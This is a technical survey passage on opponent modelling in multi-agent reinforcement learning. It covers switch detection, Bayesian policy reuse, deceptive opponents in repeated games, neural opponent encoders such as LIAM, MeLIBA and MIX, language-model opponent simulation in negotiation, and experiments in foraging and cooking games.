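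The method needs the decay because even a correct policy makes some errors when actions are random. The decay equals α · e₁ + (1 − α) · e₀, where e₁ is the expected error if the opponent follows the policy, e₀ is the expected error if the opponent picks each action with equal probability, and α controls how strict the method is. The table shows the average change in the 0.9 type's error while the opponent follows that type and after the opponent switches to the 0.2 type.

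| α | Opponent still follows the 0.9 type | Opponent has switched to the 0.2 type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.064 per move | +0.496 per move |
| 0.9 | −0.032 per move | +0.528 per move |
| 0.99 | −0.003 per move | +0.557 per move |

A stricter setting detects the switch slightly sooner. But at 0.99 the error of a correct policy barely falls on average, so a run of unlikely moves can raise the error to the threshold and cause a false alarm.

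Mridul and colleagues tested OPS-DeMo on a 10-by-10 grid where two predators try to catch two prey. The ego agent's partner switched targets every 100 steps. With OPS-DeMo, the ego agent averaged 89.97 points an episode, compared with 60.14 for an agent trained by PPO alone, and its scores varied much less. However, the PPO agent chose its actions only from the current state, so it had no memory of which prey its partner had been chasing. A network with memory might have scored closer to OPS-DeMo.

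The partner also had only two policies, both known to the agent. If the agent's bank held only the 0.9 and 0.2 types and it met the opponent that cooperates 60% of the time, both errors would tend to rise to the threshold, and the agent would keep detecting switches that never happened.

An agent that correctly detects a switch in its opponent's behavior may still respond badly. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) points out that when an agent changes its own policy mid-game, the new policy can face states and histories that it never met in training. For example, a policy trained to play whole games against a defensive opponent may have no practice at continuing from a position that another policy created.

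### Opponents that learn or deceive

These methods treat an opponent's switches as independent of what the agent does, but an opponent that learns switches in response to the agent. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) describes how Libratus, a poker program, worked out new responses between sessions of a 120,000-hand match to the bet sizes its opponents had used most. Against such an opponent, a player can find out whether a strategy works only by using it, and each use gives the opponent a chance to learn how to counter it. A strategy that has won nine of ten games can therefore have much less than a 90% chance of winning the next one.

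Yang and colleagues consider an opponent that uses Bayesian policy reuse itself, so it predicts the agent's policy and picks a response. Their method, Bayes-ToMoP, adds a second set of probabilities for what the opponent believes about the agent. It uses these to predict the opponent's next strategy, then combines the prediction with the ordinary posterior:

combined probability of the predicted strategy = (1 − c) · posterior + c

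The agent multiplies the probabilities of all other strategies by 1 − c. If the posterior gives the predicted strategy 30% and c is 0.5, its combined probability is 65%. The agent raises c while its win rate stays steady and lowers c when the win rate falls, since a simpler opponent may not be reasoning about the agent at all. Bayes-ToMoP outperformed earlier methods in two-player competitive games, but an opponent that reasons one level further could exploit it.

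An opponent can also use the agent's learning against it. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that choose actions based only on how often the opponent has taken each action. In one game, which resembles matching pennies, the learner earns 1 for matching the opponent's choice of A or B, loses 1 for a mismatch, and can sit out for a tiny reward. It always picks the option that would have earned the most against the opponent's past choices.

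The opponent alternates between B and A, starting with B. This pattern would be obvious from the order of the moves, but the learner keeps only the totals, so it misses it. Whenever B is ahead in the count, the learner picks B just as the opponent returns to A. When the counts are equal, the learner sits out. Over 100 rounds the opponent wins 51 points, whereas the best fixed mixture of A and B that it could announce in advance would win nothing. Ahmadi and colleagues call this difference the deception bonus and prove that it can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

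The bonus is zero in some games, such as those where one of the learner's actions is best whatever the opponent does. Finding the best deception against this learner is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in all large games. This gives the learner only limited protection, since a simple alternating pattern was enough to deceive it here.

A posterior over types also can't separate types that have predicted the same moves so far. Suppose the agent gives a 99% prior to "always friendly" and 1% to "friendly until the stakes are high, then hostile". Both types predict the same moves while the stakes are low, so after 1,000 friendly moves the probabilities are still 99% and 1%. The statistical test can't tell them apart either. If the agent's hypotheses don't include the second type, the agent has no reason to expect a betrayal.

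Dishonesty can be easy to recognise once it has happened. The buyer in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* originally gave a second chance to sellers it had stopped trusting, in case an early bad product had been bad luck. Live sellers who had been dishonest tended to stay dishonest, so the developers removed the second chance. This protects the buyer from repeat offenders but prevents it from finding out whether a seller has become honest.

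### When the belief model itself meets unfamiliar play

The types so far have been programs that give correct probabilities for their own behaviour in any situation. In large games, a neural network often has to learn what past moves imply, and like any other network, it can fail on unfamiliar play. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) measured this failure in Hanabi.

Off-belief learning trains agents in levels. At each level, the agent interprets past moves as if a simpler policy had made them. At the lowest level, that policy acts at random, so its moves carry no hidden meaning. The agent interprets moves using a belief model, a network that estimates the agent's own hidden cards from what the agent has observed.

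The first belief model learns from games played by the random policy, which scores close to zero. The agent then uses this model in its own games, eventually scoring about 20 points. These games last longer and reach situations that the belief model has hardly seen. To make the problem easier to measure, Cui and colleagues gave players two lives instead of three and removed a check that normally discards impossible guesses. The belief model then guessed a hand consistent with public information at only about 83% of time steps.

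Off-team belief learning uses situations from the agent's own games to teach the belief model what moves would mean if the simpler policy had made them. It takes a situation from one of these games, replaces the hidden cards with a guess from the current belief model, lets the simpler policy make the next move, and trains the belief model on the result. Half of the training uses these situations and half uses ordinary games. Training the belief model directly on the agent's games would not help, because it would learn what moves mean when the agent makes them.

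With this change, the belief model produced possible hands more than 99.5% of the time. The agents' average score with partners from other runs rose from 16.71 to 21.15 at the first level and from 22.53 to 23.83 at the third. The improvement was smaller with the check in place, from 20.17 to 21.05 at the first level.

Cui and colleagues also tried to prepare agents for specific unfamiliar partners, using 3,200 recorded games from each. The average score rose from 14.47 to 15.66 with a bot that follows its own hinting convention, and from 16.19 to 16.64 with a bot that imitates people. Both gains are modest, at roughly twice the standard error of the average scores. The agent also caused 25% fewer complete losses with the convention-following bot and 29% fewer with the imitator. In a complete loss, the team plays too many wrong cards and forfeits all its points.

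## How do neural networks learn to model opponents?

A belief model like the one in Hanabi learns from recorded play what another agent's moves imply, so nobody has to write a list of opponent types by hand. Many opponent models work this way, and most of them have three parts. An encoder reads the history of the interaction and compresses it into a vector, a short list of numbers. A decoder uses the vector to predict something about the opponent, such as its next action. The policy receives the vector together with the ego agent's current observation and chooses an action:

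z = encoder(history so far)

prediction = decoder(z)

action = a draw from policy(current observation, z)

When the decoder predicts badly, the learning algorithm adjusts both the decoder and the encoder, so the encoder learns to keep the information useful for prediction. After training, the designer can discard the decoder. The weights of the encoder and the policy then stay fixed, but z changes as the history grows, and the ego agent's behaviour changes with it. Early in a game, z reflects an average over the training opponents. Later it moves towards those that tend to play like the current opponent.

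Someone still has to supply the training opponents, and z may not be useful with an opponent unlike any of them. Designs differ mainly in what the decoder predicts and in the encoder's inputs, which determine what data the agent needs in deployment.

### Hand-picked features in DRON

DRON, the network that He and colleagues tested on the soccer game in 2016, reads features of the opponent's play that the researchers chose. These include how often the opponent approached the ego agent, avoided it, headed for either goal or stood still, and how often it took the ball. One version simply joins these features to the description of the state. Another has several "experts", each of which estimates the return from every action, and a gating network that weights the experts according to the opponent's features:

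Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ · Qᵢ(s, a)

DRON's formula resembles Q-Mixing's, but its experts train together instead of each training against a separate opponent. They can specialise if that improves their estimates. The decoder is optional because the reward signal alone can shape the description of the opponent.

Against the offensive mode, an ordinary network trained on both modes averaged 0.811, compared with 0.897 for a specialist. The two versions of DRON closed most of that gap, averaging 0.875 and 0.870. Against the defensive mode, the ordinary network averaged 0.498, almost the same as the specialist's 0.504, and DRON did slightly worse than both.

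Choosing the features took knowledge of soccer, and another game would need different ones.

### Variational autoencoders and held-out opponents

Papoudakis and Albrecht (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems*, let the encoder find the features itself. The encoder in a variational autoencoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the vector, then draws z from that range. Training maximises

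accuracy of the decoder's predictions − β · D(encoder's distribution, standard bell curve)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. The second term discourages the encoder from storing details that don't improve the predictions, which here concern the opponent's actions.

The first version of the model takes the opponent's observations and actions as input, even in deployment. In poker, that would mean seeing the other player's cards. The second version takes only the ego agent's observations, actions and rewards as input, plus a marker for the end of an episode. Its decoder still learns from the opponent's data, but only during training.

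For each of four games, Papoudakis and Albrecht prepared ten opponents, five for training and five for testing. The first version scored higher than the second with the training opponents in every game. But it overfitted, and did poorly with new opponents in the two games that involve communication, where each opponent has its own code for naming colours. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra data, because the two versions used different reinforcement learning algorithms and only the second used the reward signal to train its encoder.

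Removing the rewards and the end marker from the second version's input barely changed its scores with training opponents but lowered its scores with new ones in the same two games. Rewards may help with a new speaker because they show whether the agent understood the message, regardless of which code the speaker uses.

They also estimated how much information z contained about which of the five training opponents the agent was facing. A rival method's vectors contained more of this information than those from either version of their method. Their second version still earned higher returns than the rival in more than half of the tests, so a vector can identify the opponent well without helping the agent respond to it.

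### LIAM and the ego agent's own view

Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed the idea of relying on local information into a method called LIAM. Its encoder reads only the ego agent's observations and past actions. The decoder reconstructs what the opponent currently observes and does, and training minimises

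(reconstructed observation − actual observation)² − ln(probability given to the actual action)

One test game shows what the encoder can learn this way. Two agents must each walk to the landmark of their own colour, but each sees only the other's colour, so they must tell each other by message. In one episode the ego agent was red. The decoder began with about the same value for all three colours. By step 7 it favoured blue, and the agent set off for the blue landmark. After about ten steps, having sent several different messages and seen its partner's reactions, the agent turned towards red. Across episodes, the decoder identified both the agent's own colour and the partner's action more than 90% of the time after ten steps.

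In a cooperative, a competitive and a mixed game, LIAM's returns were closer to those of a version that sees the opponent's data in deployment than to those of an agent with memory but no decoder. The agent with memory could also adapt during an episode, so LIAM's advantage over it came from learning to reconstruct the opponent's data. Training an encoder to identify the opponent worked almost as well as LIAM in the colour game, where the opponents' codes were clearly different, but worse in the other two, where the network couldn't tell the opponents apart.

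These results all use opponents from the training set, so they show adaptation to familiar opponents, not robustness to opponent shift. LIAM also needs the opponent's actions to affect what the ego agent observes. Otherwise the encoder has nothing to learn from, and z stays at an average over the training opponents.

### Character, current state and uncertainty in MeLIBA

LIAM's experiments used opponents that respond only to what they currently observe. An opponent that remembers past moves is harder to describe with one vector. MeLIBA, the method introduced in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), therefore infers both a fixed "character" and a "mental state" that can change at every step. If a player retaliates after three defections, that rule is part of its character, and the number of defections so far is part of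 its mental state. MeLIBA's decoder predicts all of the opponent's remaining actions in the game.

MeLIBA also gives the policy the whole distribution over these descriptions, whereas Papoudakis and Albrecht's agents received a single draw from it. This difference matters in the trust example. If an opponent is friendly with probability 0.6, trusting is worth −1 on average and guarding is worth 1, so the agent should guard. A policy that receives one draw gets "friendly" six times in ten, and that draw looks the same whether the probability was 60% or 99%. If the policy trusts on every "friendly" draw and guards otherwise, it averages 0.6 · (−1) + 0.4 · 1 = −0.2.

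With the whole distribution, the policy can learn when to take a risk to find out more, as in the ten-round version of the example. Zintgraf and colleagues aim to approximate the best behaviour for a given prior, which in practice is the distribution of opponents used in training. If deployed opponents come from a different distribution, that behaviour may no longer be the best. MeLIBA also assumes that every agent sees the full state and everyone's actions.

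### Predicting where the opponent will end up

Predicting an opponent's actions several steps ahead is difficult because many sequences lead to the same result. Yu, Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Opponent Modeling based on Subgoal Inference*, give the example of an opponent walking from square (0, 0) to (2, 2). It can take six four-step routes, and an observer who knows the destination doesn't need to know which one. Their method, OMG, trains its encoder to infer a subgoal, which is a future state that the opponent is heading for. After an episode, OMG selects a subgoal for each step from the states that followed it, using the ego agent's own estimates of their value.

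Opponents with different policies can pass through the same states, so an unfamiliar opponent may still have familiar subgoals. One study compared two learners in an 11-by-11 grid with two rewards, where the opponent heads for one or the other and only the first player to reach a reward gets it. One learner takes the opponent's action as input, and the other takes the opponent's subgoal. After 100,000 training steps, the subgoal learner had good estimates for the routes to both rewards, while the action learner had them for only one. By ten million steps the difference was much smaller, so part of the advantage is faster learning.

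OMG uses the full state to predict where the opponent is going, whereas Petran and Edelkamp's foraging agent uses partial observations. The agent outputs a probability for each location and learns from where opponents actually went.

### Making similar opponents look similar

None of these training targets directly requires similar opponents to have similar vectors. Jiang, Yu and Lu (2021), in *Metric Policy Representations for Opponent Modeling*, train for this. For opponents i and j, the encoder minimises

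(distance between zᵢ and zⱼ − distance between policies i and j)²

To measure the distance between two policies, the ego agent plays against each without changing its own behaviour and records how often each pair of actions occurs. If actions are discrete, the distance is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two sets of frequencies, taken in both directions. In deployment, the encoder needs only the ego agent's observations.

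In one test, a defender chases the ego agent when the agent comes within a set distance of a target, and otherwise returns to the target. The agent trained against defenders with chase distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.75 and 1.0, then met one with a distance of 0.5. The vectors representing the defenders reflected the order of their chase distances, including the new one, and the agent scored higher than agents whose encoders predicted actions or only told opponents apart.

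An opponent whose behaviour falls between that of two familiar ones is a fairly easy case. In a second test, opponents pulled a ball away from the centre in random directions, some with more force than any training opponent, and the method again did best. It also did best for a goalkeeper facing seven new shooters, but the training set in that experiment contained the same shooter twice under different labels, which put the rival method that pushes differently labelled opponents apart at a disadvantage.

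Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that action frequencies leave out the order of moves. An opponent that alternates between two actions can have the same action frequencies as one that picks between them at random, though only the first is predictable.

| Design | What training targets | What the agent needs in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| DRON | The ego agent's returns | Hand-picked features of the opponent's play |
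| Variational autoencoder, first version | The opponent's actions | The opponent's observations and actions |
| Variational autoencoder, second version | The opponent's actions | The ego agent's observations, actions and rewards |
| LIAM | The opponent's observations and actions | The ego agent's observations and actions |
| MeLIBA | The opponent's future actions | The full state and everyone's actions |
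| OMG | A future state | The full state and everyone's actions |
| Metric policy representations | Distances between opponents | The ego agent's observations |

Even the designs that need little information about opponents in deployment learn from records of what the opponents did. A simulator can easily produce these records, but records of what a person could see at each moment are harder to get.

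### Mixer of Intention Experts

Each of these designs fixes in advance what the vector should capture. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which argues that the best choice depends on the game, introduces a method that learns several representations and weights them. The method is called Mixer of Intention Experts, or MIX. It has four encoders, each of which reads the ego agent's observation and previous action and remembers earlier ones. They learn to predict:

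- the opponent's next action
- the opponent's current observation
- the state one or two steps ahead
- the ego agent's total reward over the next two to ten steps

MIX converts the four outputs into vectors e₁ to e₄ of equal length, and a gating network combines them:

z = w₁ ⊙ e₁ + w₂ ⊙ e₂ + w₃ ⊙ e₃ + w₄ ⊙ e₄

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Each entry has its own four weights, which sum to 1. If the first entries of the four vectors are 2, 0, 1 and −1 and their weights are 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, the first entry of z is 1.2. The encoders learn only from their own prediction tasks, but the gating network learns together with the policy, so it can give more weight to whatever raises the ego agent's return.

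Three of the encoders minimise the squared error of their predictions. The reward encoder uses a contrastive loss, which works like a matching exercise. Training takes a batch of moments from past games, and for each moment the network has to pick out the return R that actually followed from among all the returns in the batch:

loss = −ln( exp(score(z, R)) / Σⱼ exp(score(z, Rⱼ)) )

When four candidates have equal scores, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. It falls to about 0.11 when the correct return gets 90% of the weight. In predator-prey, training the reward encoder to minimise squared error instead of this loss led to noticeably lower returns.

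The paper justifies the reward encoder with a bound on uncertainty. Write H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(z; r) is the amount by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about r, the sequence of the next few rewards. If G is the total discounted reward from now on and o is the ego agent's observation, then

H(G | o, z) ≤ H(r) − I(z; r) + C

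The proof splits G into the next few rewards and all later rewards. Uncertainty about a total is at most the sum of the uncertainties about its parts. The later part contributes C, which doesn't depend on z. The early part is no more uncertain than the individual rewards in it, and z reduces that uncertainty to H(r) − I(z; r). For example, if the next reward is equally likely to be a win or a loss, H(r) is 1 bit, and a vector z that carries 0.4 bits of information about it lowers the upper limit on the uncertainty about G to 0.6 bits plus C.

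Lowering this limit doesn't always lower the uncertainty itself. If z only repeats what the observation already shows about future rewards, I(z; r) rises but the policy gets no new information.

The experimenters compared MIX with LIAM, MeLIBA, OMG and an agent without an opponent model. All used PPO to learn the policy.

| Game | Familiar opponents | Unfamiliar opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | MIX and LIAM ahead of the rest | MIX and LIAM ahead of the rest |
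| Predator-prey, limited sight | MIX ahead | MIX level or ahead |
| Foraging, full view | MIX ahead, but level with OMG unless opponents were very diverse | MIX level or ahead, except that OMG was slightly ahead with the least diverse opponents |
| Football, six opponents | MIX clearly ahead | Not tested |

Scores generally fell for every method when the opponents were unfamiliar, and the results became noisier. Modelling several aspects of the opponent improved play against unfamiliar opponents but did not eliminate the drop in scores.

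The most useful encoder depended on the game. In Kuhn poker, an agent that used only the opponent-observation encoder did slightly better than MIX. A hand lasts only two or three steps, and the main unknown is the opponent's card, which is part of the opponent's observation. The reward encoder alone worked best of the four in predator-prey and foraging but struggled in poker, while the action encoder was usually poor but did well in football. Each encoder performed badly on its own in at least one game, whereas MIX was always the best or close to it.

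OMG did poorly in predator-prey, and with the least diverse opponents it scored below the agent without an opponent model. The experimenters attribute this to the difficulty of predicting a future state from a limited view. But OMG and MeLIBA were designed for full visibility, and the experimenters had to restrict their inputs for this game and for poker.

MIX did better than a single encoder of the same total size trained on all four predictions. It also did better than versions that joined the four vectors without weights or let the gating network pick just one at each step, so its advantage doesn't come only from having more encoders. MIX takes 5.18 milliseconds per step, compared with 1.83 for the agent without an opponent model. It trained in 4.3 hours, while OMG took 8.5 and MeLIBA 25.6.

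The ego agent's rewards depend on its own play as well as the opponent's, so a vector trained to predict them may not contain much information about the opponent. To check, the experimenters froze the encoders and trained a simple linear classifier to identify the opponent from z, using 1,600 episodes for training and 400 for testing. Both the reward encoder's vector and the combined one identified the opponent well above chance in poker, predator-prey and foraging. They also did better than the vector from an encoder with random weights, which can contain some information about the opponent simply because it summarises the history. The classifier only had to recognise opponents from the training set, so the test doesn't show how the vectors represent a new one.

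### Adapting from context

A transformer, the type of network behind language models, can serve as both the encoder and the policy. It uses a mechanism called attention to learn which earlier parts of a sequence to use at each step. If it trains on games against many opponents, with recent play in its input, it can learn to respond differently to different histories. This is called in-context learning because the agent adapts to the information in its input while its weights stay fixed. *StratFormer* (2026) uses this approach in games with hidden information, without a separate component for inferring the opponent's strategy.

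The length of the history limits what such a model can learn about an opponent. According to *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024), a longer history lets the agent model more opponents but requires a larger network and more training.

Jing, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search*, combine in-context learning with planning. Their method, OMIS, first trains a best response to each training opponent and records games between the two. A transformer then learns three things from the records: the best response's action, the opponent's action and the ego agent's expected return. In deployment, it reads parts of recent episodes and the current episode so far. At each step, OMIS does the following:

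1. For each legal action, imagine several short continuations, using the transformer to predict both players' moves.
2. Add the rewards in each continuation to the expected return from its last state, and average the results.
3. Take the action with the highest average if that value exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, take the action that the transformer suggests without search.

The threshold is there because errors in the predicted moves make the search unreliable in some states. The search also requires the rules of the game, including the probability of each next state.

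Jing and colleagues prove that, if the network fits its training data well enough, the version without search treats an unfamiliar opponent as the training opponent with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. If the training opponents were the 0.9 and 0.2 types from the previous section, this version would treat the 60% cooperator as the 0.9 type, the same mistake the Bayesian agent makes.

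Search provably doesn't make OMIS's policy worse against the opponent that OMIS has inferred. If that inference is wrong, search can improve the response to the wrong opponent. In experiments where opponents switched to a new policy between episodes, OMIS still adapted more effectively and consistently than earlier methods in competitive, cooperative and mixed games.

Training with more opponents can make such mistakes smaller. The method in *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling* keeps generating new opponents with different strengths and styles, so that an opponent met in deployment is more likely to resemble one from training.

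### Language models that simulate the other side

A language model is trained on a lot of text about how people bargain, so it may be able to imitate a new counterpart after a few conversations. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in repeated negotiations. In one game, a seller's cost is 43, a buyer can pay up to 63, and neither knows the other's limit. A deal at 50 earns the seller 7 and the buyer 13, and if they don't reach a deal, both earn nothing.

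Keeping a record of past negotiations was not enough. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained 20 times with the whole history available, their results in the last five rounds were mostly much the same as in the first five. The researchers therefore added an explicit opponent model, which works without changing any weights:

1. A language model reads the earlier negotiations, summarises how the counterpart behaves and then plays its part. When unsure, it leans towards replies that favour the ego agent, which encourages the agent to try things.
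2. The ego agent thinks of several strategies, usually five, and writes a message for each.
3. It simulates the rest of the negotiation after each message and sends the one that led to the highest reward.

The steps follow fictitious play, a classical method in which a player assumes that its opponent will keep choosing each action as often as it has in the past, and responds accordingly. In small games, a version with some added randomness does almost as well in the long run as the best fixed strategy, even if the opponent changes. That guarantee doesn't directly apply to conversations, where the same message rarely occurs twice.

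Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a poor opponent model can distort the simulations. Let εₕ be the model's error at the opponent's turn h, meaning the largest difference between the probability that the model gives to any set of replies and the true probability. With rewards between 0 and 1,

error in a strategy's estimated value ≤ sum of εₕ over the opponent's remaining turns

If the opponent has five turns left and the error is 0.05 at each, the estimate is off by at most 0.25. An error of that size could still reverse the ranking of two similar messages.

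The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, in both roles of the buying game and both playing orders of a resource-trading game. The method gave the largest improvement in 11 of the 12 cases. For Qwen3 as the buyer, the gain was 10.04, compared with 4.06 for the best alternative. Other differences were negligible, such as 2.80 against 2.78 for Claude as the seller. The method still worked when the seller's cost changed every round, so the agent had learned more than a particular price.

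Asking a model to run the same simulations in its own reasoning, within a single query, was usually less effective. Letting it think for longer was also usually less effective, and sometimes lowered its score. But these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may adapt better without help.

*SOM* (2026) gives the simulation more structure by building a causal graph of the opponent's decision. The graph starts from observations, typically the ego agent's own, and leads through intermediate factors to the opponent's action. A language model fills in each factor in order, guided by examples from the same opponent. This makes a wrong prediction easier to trace to a particular step.

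## When does modelling help against opponents not seen in training?

Opponent models often raise scores against familiar opponents, but the gain is less reliable with unfamiliar ones. In some tests with new opponents, for example, MIX only matched competing methods. In experiments from 2026, modelling helped most when the other agent had a goal that the ego agent couldn't observe, or when different partners required very different responses. But many of these experiments changed several things at once, so the higher scores may not always come from the inference.

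### A foraging game with limited sight

Petran and Edelkamp designed their foraging study to find out when an opponent model is worth having. On their main map, seven pieces of food are scattered behind walls, and each agent sees at most 2 or 5 squares away. The map is symmetric, so two equally good players would average 3.5 pieces each.

The opponent model is a transformer that takes in up to 50 past observations and the changes between them, which can show, for instance, that the opponent has just walked out of view. It outputs a heatmap giving the probability that each grid cell is the opponent's destination. After each game, a program creates the training labels by working backwards and labelling every step with the place where the opponent next picked up food.

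The agent's main network estimates the return from each move. It receives the heatmap as an extra layer of the map, alongside the walls and the food. The baseline agent uses the same network without the heatmap.

In early trials, Petran and Edelkamp trained the main network and the opponent model together from scratch. The main network learned to ignore the opponent model's heatmap while it was still noise, and kept ignoring it after that. They therefore trained the opponent model first, on games between scripted players.

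The agents then met three scripted opponents:

- The greedy forager heads for the nearest food it knows of, unless it believes the ego agent is closer. Both agents trained only against this opponent.
- The simple forager picks a piece of food at random and keeps going until that piece is gone.
- The tracker sees the whole map. It races to the food nearest the ego agent that it can reach first, then waits there to block the agent.

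The table shows how much food the agents collected on average. In these runs, each training update used three actual rewards and the network's estimate of the rewards after them. The last column gives the average difference over three training runs and its standard deviation.

| Opponent | Sight | Baseline | With heatmap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy forager (familiar) | 2 | 2.69 | 3.33 | +0.64 ± 0.20 |
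| Greedy forager (familiar) | 5 | 3.09 | 3.50 | +0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Simple forager (new) | 2 | 2.46 | 2.77 | +0.31 ± 0.31 |
| Simple forager (new) | 5 | 2.29 | 2.81 | +0.52 ± 0.10 |
| Tracker (new) | 2 | 1.97 | 2.09 | +0.12 ± 0.39 |
| Tracker (new) | 5 | 2.27 | 2.29 | +0.02 ± 0.09 |

The estimates are very uncertain because they come from only three runs. Against the simple forager, a rough 95% interval for the gain is 0.3 to 0.8 at long sight, but −0.5 to 1.1 at short sight. Against the tracker, the interval is −0.2 to 0.2 at long sight, and the short-sight result is too noisy to interpret. So the difference in gain between the two opponents is clear only at long sight.

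The heatmap raised scores against the new forager, but it didn't consistently reduce the drop in score when the opponent changed. When the simple forager replaced the greedy one, the agent with the heatmap collected 0.56 fewer pieces of food at short sight and 0.69 fewer at long sight, compared with 0.23 and 0.80 fewer for the baseline. Even with the heatmap, the agent collected less than half the food against an opponent that picks its targets at random.

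### Why predicting the tracker adds little

Petran and Edelkamp attribute the tracker result to what the ego agent already knows. A forager's destination is hidden from the ego agent, but the forager's path gives clues to it. A tracker's destination depends on the ego agent's own position, which it knows without a model. If the ego agent is two squares from food in a corner, it can expect a tracker to head for that food, whereas a simple forager could be heading for any piece on the map.

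The agent also has difficulty exploiting a prediction about the tracker, because the tracker changes its destination when the agent turns towards other food. In this pursuit, the tracker gives up about 2.2 pieces of food to deny the agent roughly one.

The argument doesn't apply to every opponent that reacts to the ego agent. If an opponent retaliates against betrayal, for example, the agent may still have to infer how many betrayals the opponent will tolerate.

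Another possible reason the heatmap was of little use against the tracker is that the opponent model's pre-training games included both foragers but not the tracker. The simple forager was therefore new only to the main network, while the tracker was new to the opponent model as well. Adding tracker games to the pre-training data would test this explanation.

### Blanking the heatmap

An opponent model can give the agent useful information during play. It can also make training steadier, which produces a better policy even if the agent later loses that information. To separate the two effects, Petran and Edelkamp set every value in the heatmap to zero after training and tested the agents again.

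They did this for the agents above and for others whose updates used only one actual reward, which makes learning less stable. The table shows the advantage over the baseline before and after blanking.

| Opponent | Sight | Three-reward updates | One-reward updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple forager | 2 | +0.31 → −0.37 | +0.66 → +0.42 |
| Simple forager | 5 | +0.52 → +0.28 | +1.16 → +0.92 |
| Tracker | 2 | +0.12 → −0.26 | +0.52 → +0.52 |
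| Tracker | 5 | +0.02 → −0.10 | +1.13 → +0.87 |

With one-reward updates, the baseline often trained badly. With long sight, all three baseline runs ended with less than half of the 3.5 pieces that an equal player would collect. With short sight, one baseline run collapsed completely and is excluded from the comparison. No agent with the heatmap collapsed. Most of these agents' advantage over the baseline remained when the heatmap was blanked, so that part came from steadier training.

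With three-reward updates, the baseline trained well and blanking the heatmap usually removed the whole advantage, which suggests that the agent was using the heatmap's information during play. But the values in a real heatmap always add up to 1, so a blank one is also an input the network was never trained on, and the drop combines the effects of lost information and unfamiliar input. The unfamiliar input probably helps explain why the blanked agent often did worse than a baseline that had never had a heatmap. Swapping in a heatmap from a different game would remove the information while keeping the input realistic.

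The heatmap was also less useful when the game was easier. On a second map, with five pieces of food close together, the heatmap's advantage was at most 0.23 pieces wherever the baseline trained successfully. Losing a race there matters little because there is more food nearby.

On the main map, a simpler aid could replace much of the heatmap's benefit. Petran and Edelkamp gave both agents a belief map, which is a running estimate of where the food and the opponent were. Averaged over both kinds of update, the heatmap's advantage against the greedy forager then fell from 0.96 to 0.04 at long sight, partly because the agent with the heatmap got worse. At short sight, where the agent has more to infer, it fell only from 0.90 to 0.60.

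### Predicting a partner that is out of view

Hidden goals also matter in cooperation. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies Burrito-PO, a cooking game in which each cook sees only a 7-by-7 window around itself. The paper's method, PIP, changes both the training partners and the agent.

A variational autoencoder generates the training partners. Two different partners can look alike from a single cook's view, so the encoder may give them similar descriptions. PIP first trains a teacher encoder on both cooks' observations, then trains a student encoder to match the teacher's descriptions using only one cook's observations.

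The agent has belief networks that estimate where its partner is, what the partner will do next and how it tends to behave over a longer period. The networks learn from the partner's recorded positions and actions, but in deployment they use only the agent's own observations.

Yang and colleagues tested PIP with 12 partners not used in its training. Each had learned to favour or avoid certain jobs, such as washing plates. PIP scored 249.0 in the most open kitchen and 125.8 in a ring-shaped one, compared with 165.5 and 77.3 for the best of six other methods. In a kitchen that forces the cooks to divide the work, PIP scored 25.4 and the best other method scored 24.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

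The next table separates the two parts of PIP in the open kitchen. The top-left entry is for GAMMA, an earlier method that also trains agents with generated partners.

| Training partners | Without beliefs | With beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generator | 163.3 | 183.1 |
| PIP's generator | 181.6 | 249.0 |

The belief networks added 67 points with PIP's generator and about 20 with the ordinary one, though the standard errors are too large to rule out chance for the smaller gain. The agent may need varied training partners before it can learn to use its predictions well.

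Yang and colleagues also removed the belief networks' signal from trained agents, much as Petran and Edelkamp blanked the heatmap. Scores fell most with the partners that spent the most time out of view, as we would expect if the signal replaces missing observations.

But finding a hidden partner probably explains only part of PIP's success. When the researchers retrained the methods with a full view of the open kitchen, so that the partner was never hidden, PIP's lead over GAMMA was even larger (256.2 to 143.3). Better training partners or predictions of future actions may matter more in that setting.

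Sixty-six people played one two-minute game with each of PIP, GAMMA and GOAT, which searches for generated partners the agent handles badly. The agents were anonymous and the order was random. Participants averaged 476.0 points with PIP, 355.7 with GAMMA and 370.4 with GOAT, and 48 of them ranked PIP first. None of them played with a version of PIP that lacked beliefs, so the result supports the method as a whole but doesn't show how much the inference contributed.

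### Choosing among prepared responses

An agent can also use its inference to choose between prepared policies, as PLASTIC-Policy does. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, do this in Overcooked. ("Theory of mind" means the ability to reason about what others believe and want.) Their method has four steps:

1. Train ten pairs of agents with different random bonuses for actions such as picking up a plate.
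2. Group the pairs by how well they play together. The similarity of two pairs is their combined score after swapping partners, divided by their combined score with their own partners.
3. Train one response to each group. Also train a network for each group that predicts a partner's next task, such as putting an onion in a particular pot, and a general network that learns from all groups.
4. During play, find the group whose network agrees best with the general network, and use the response for that group.

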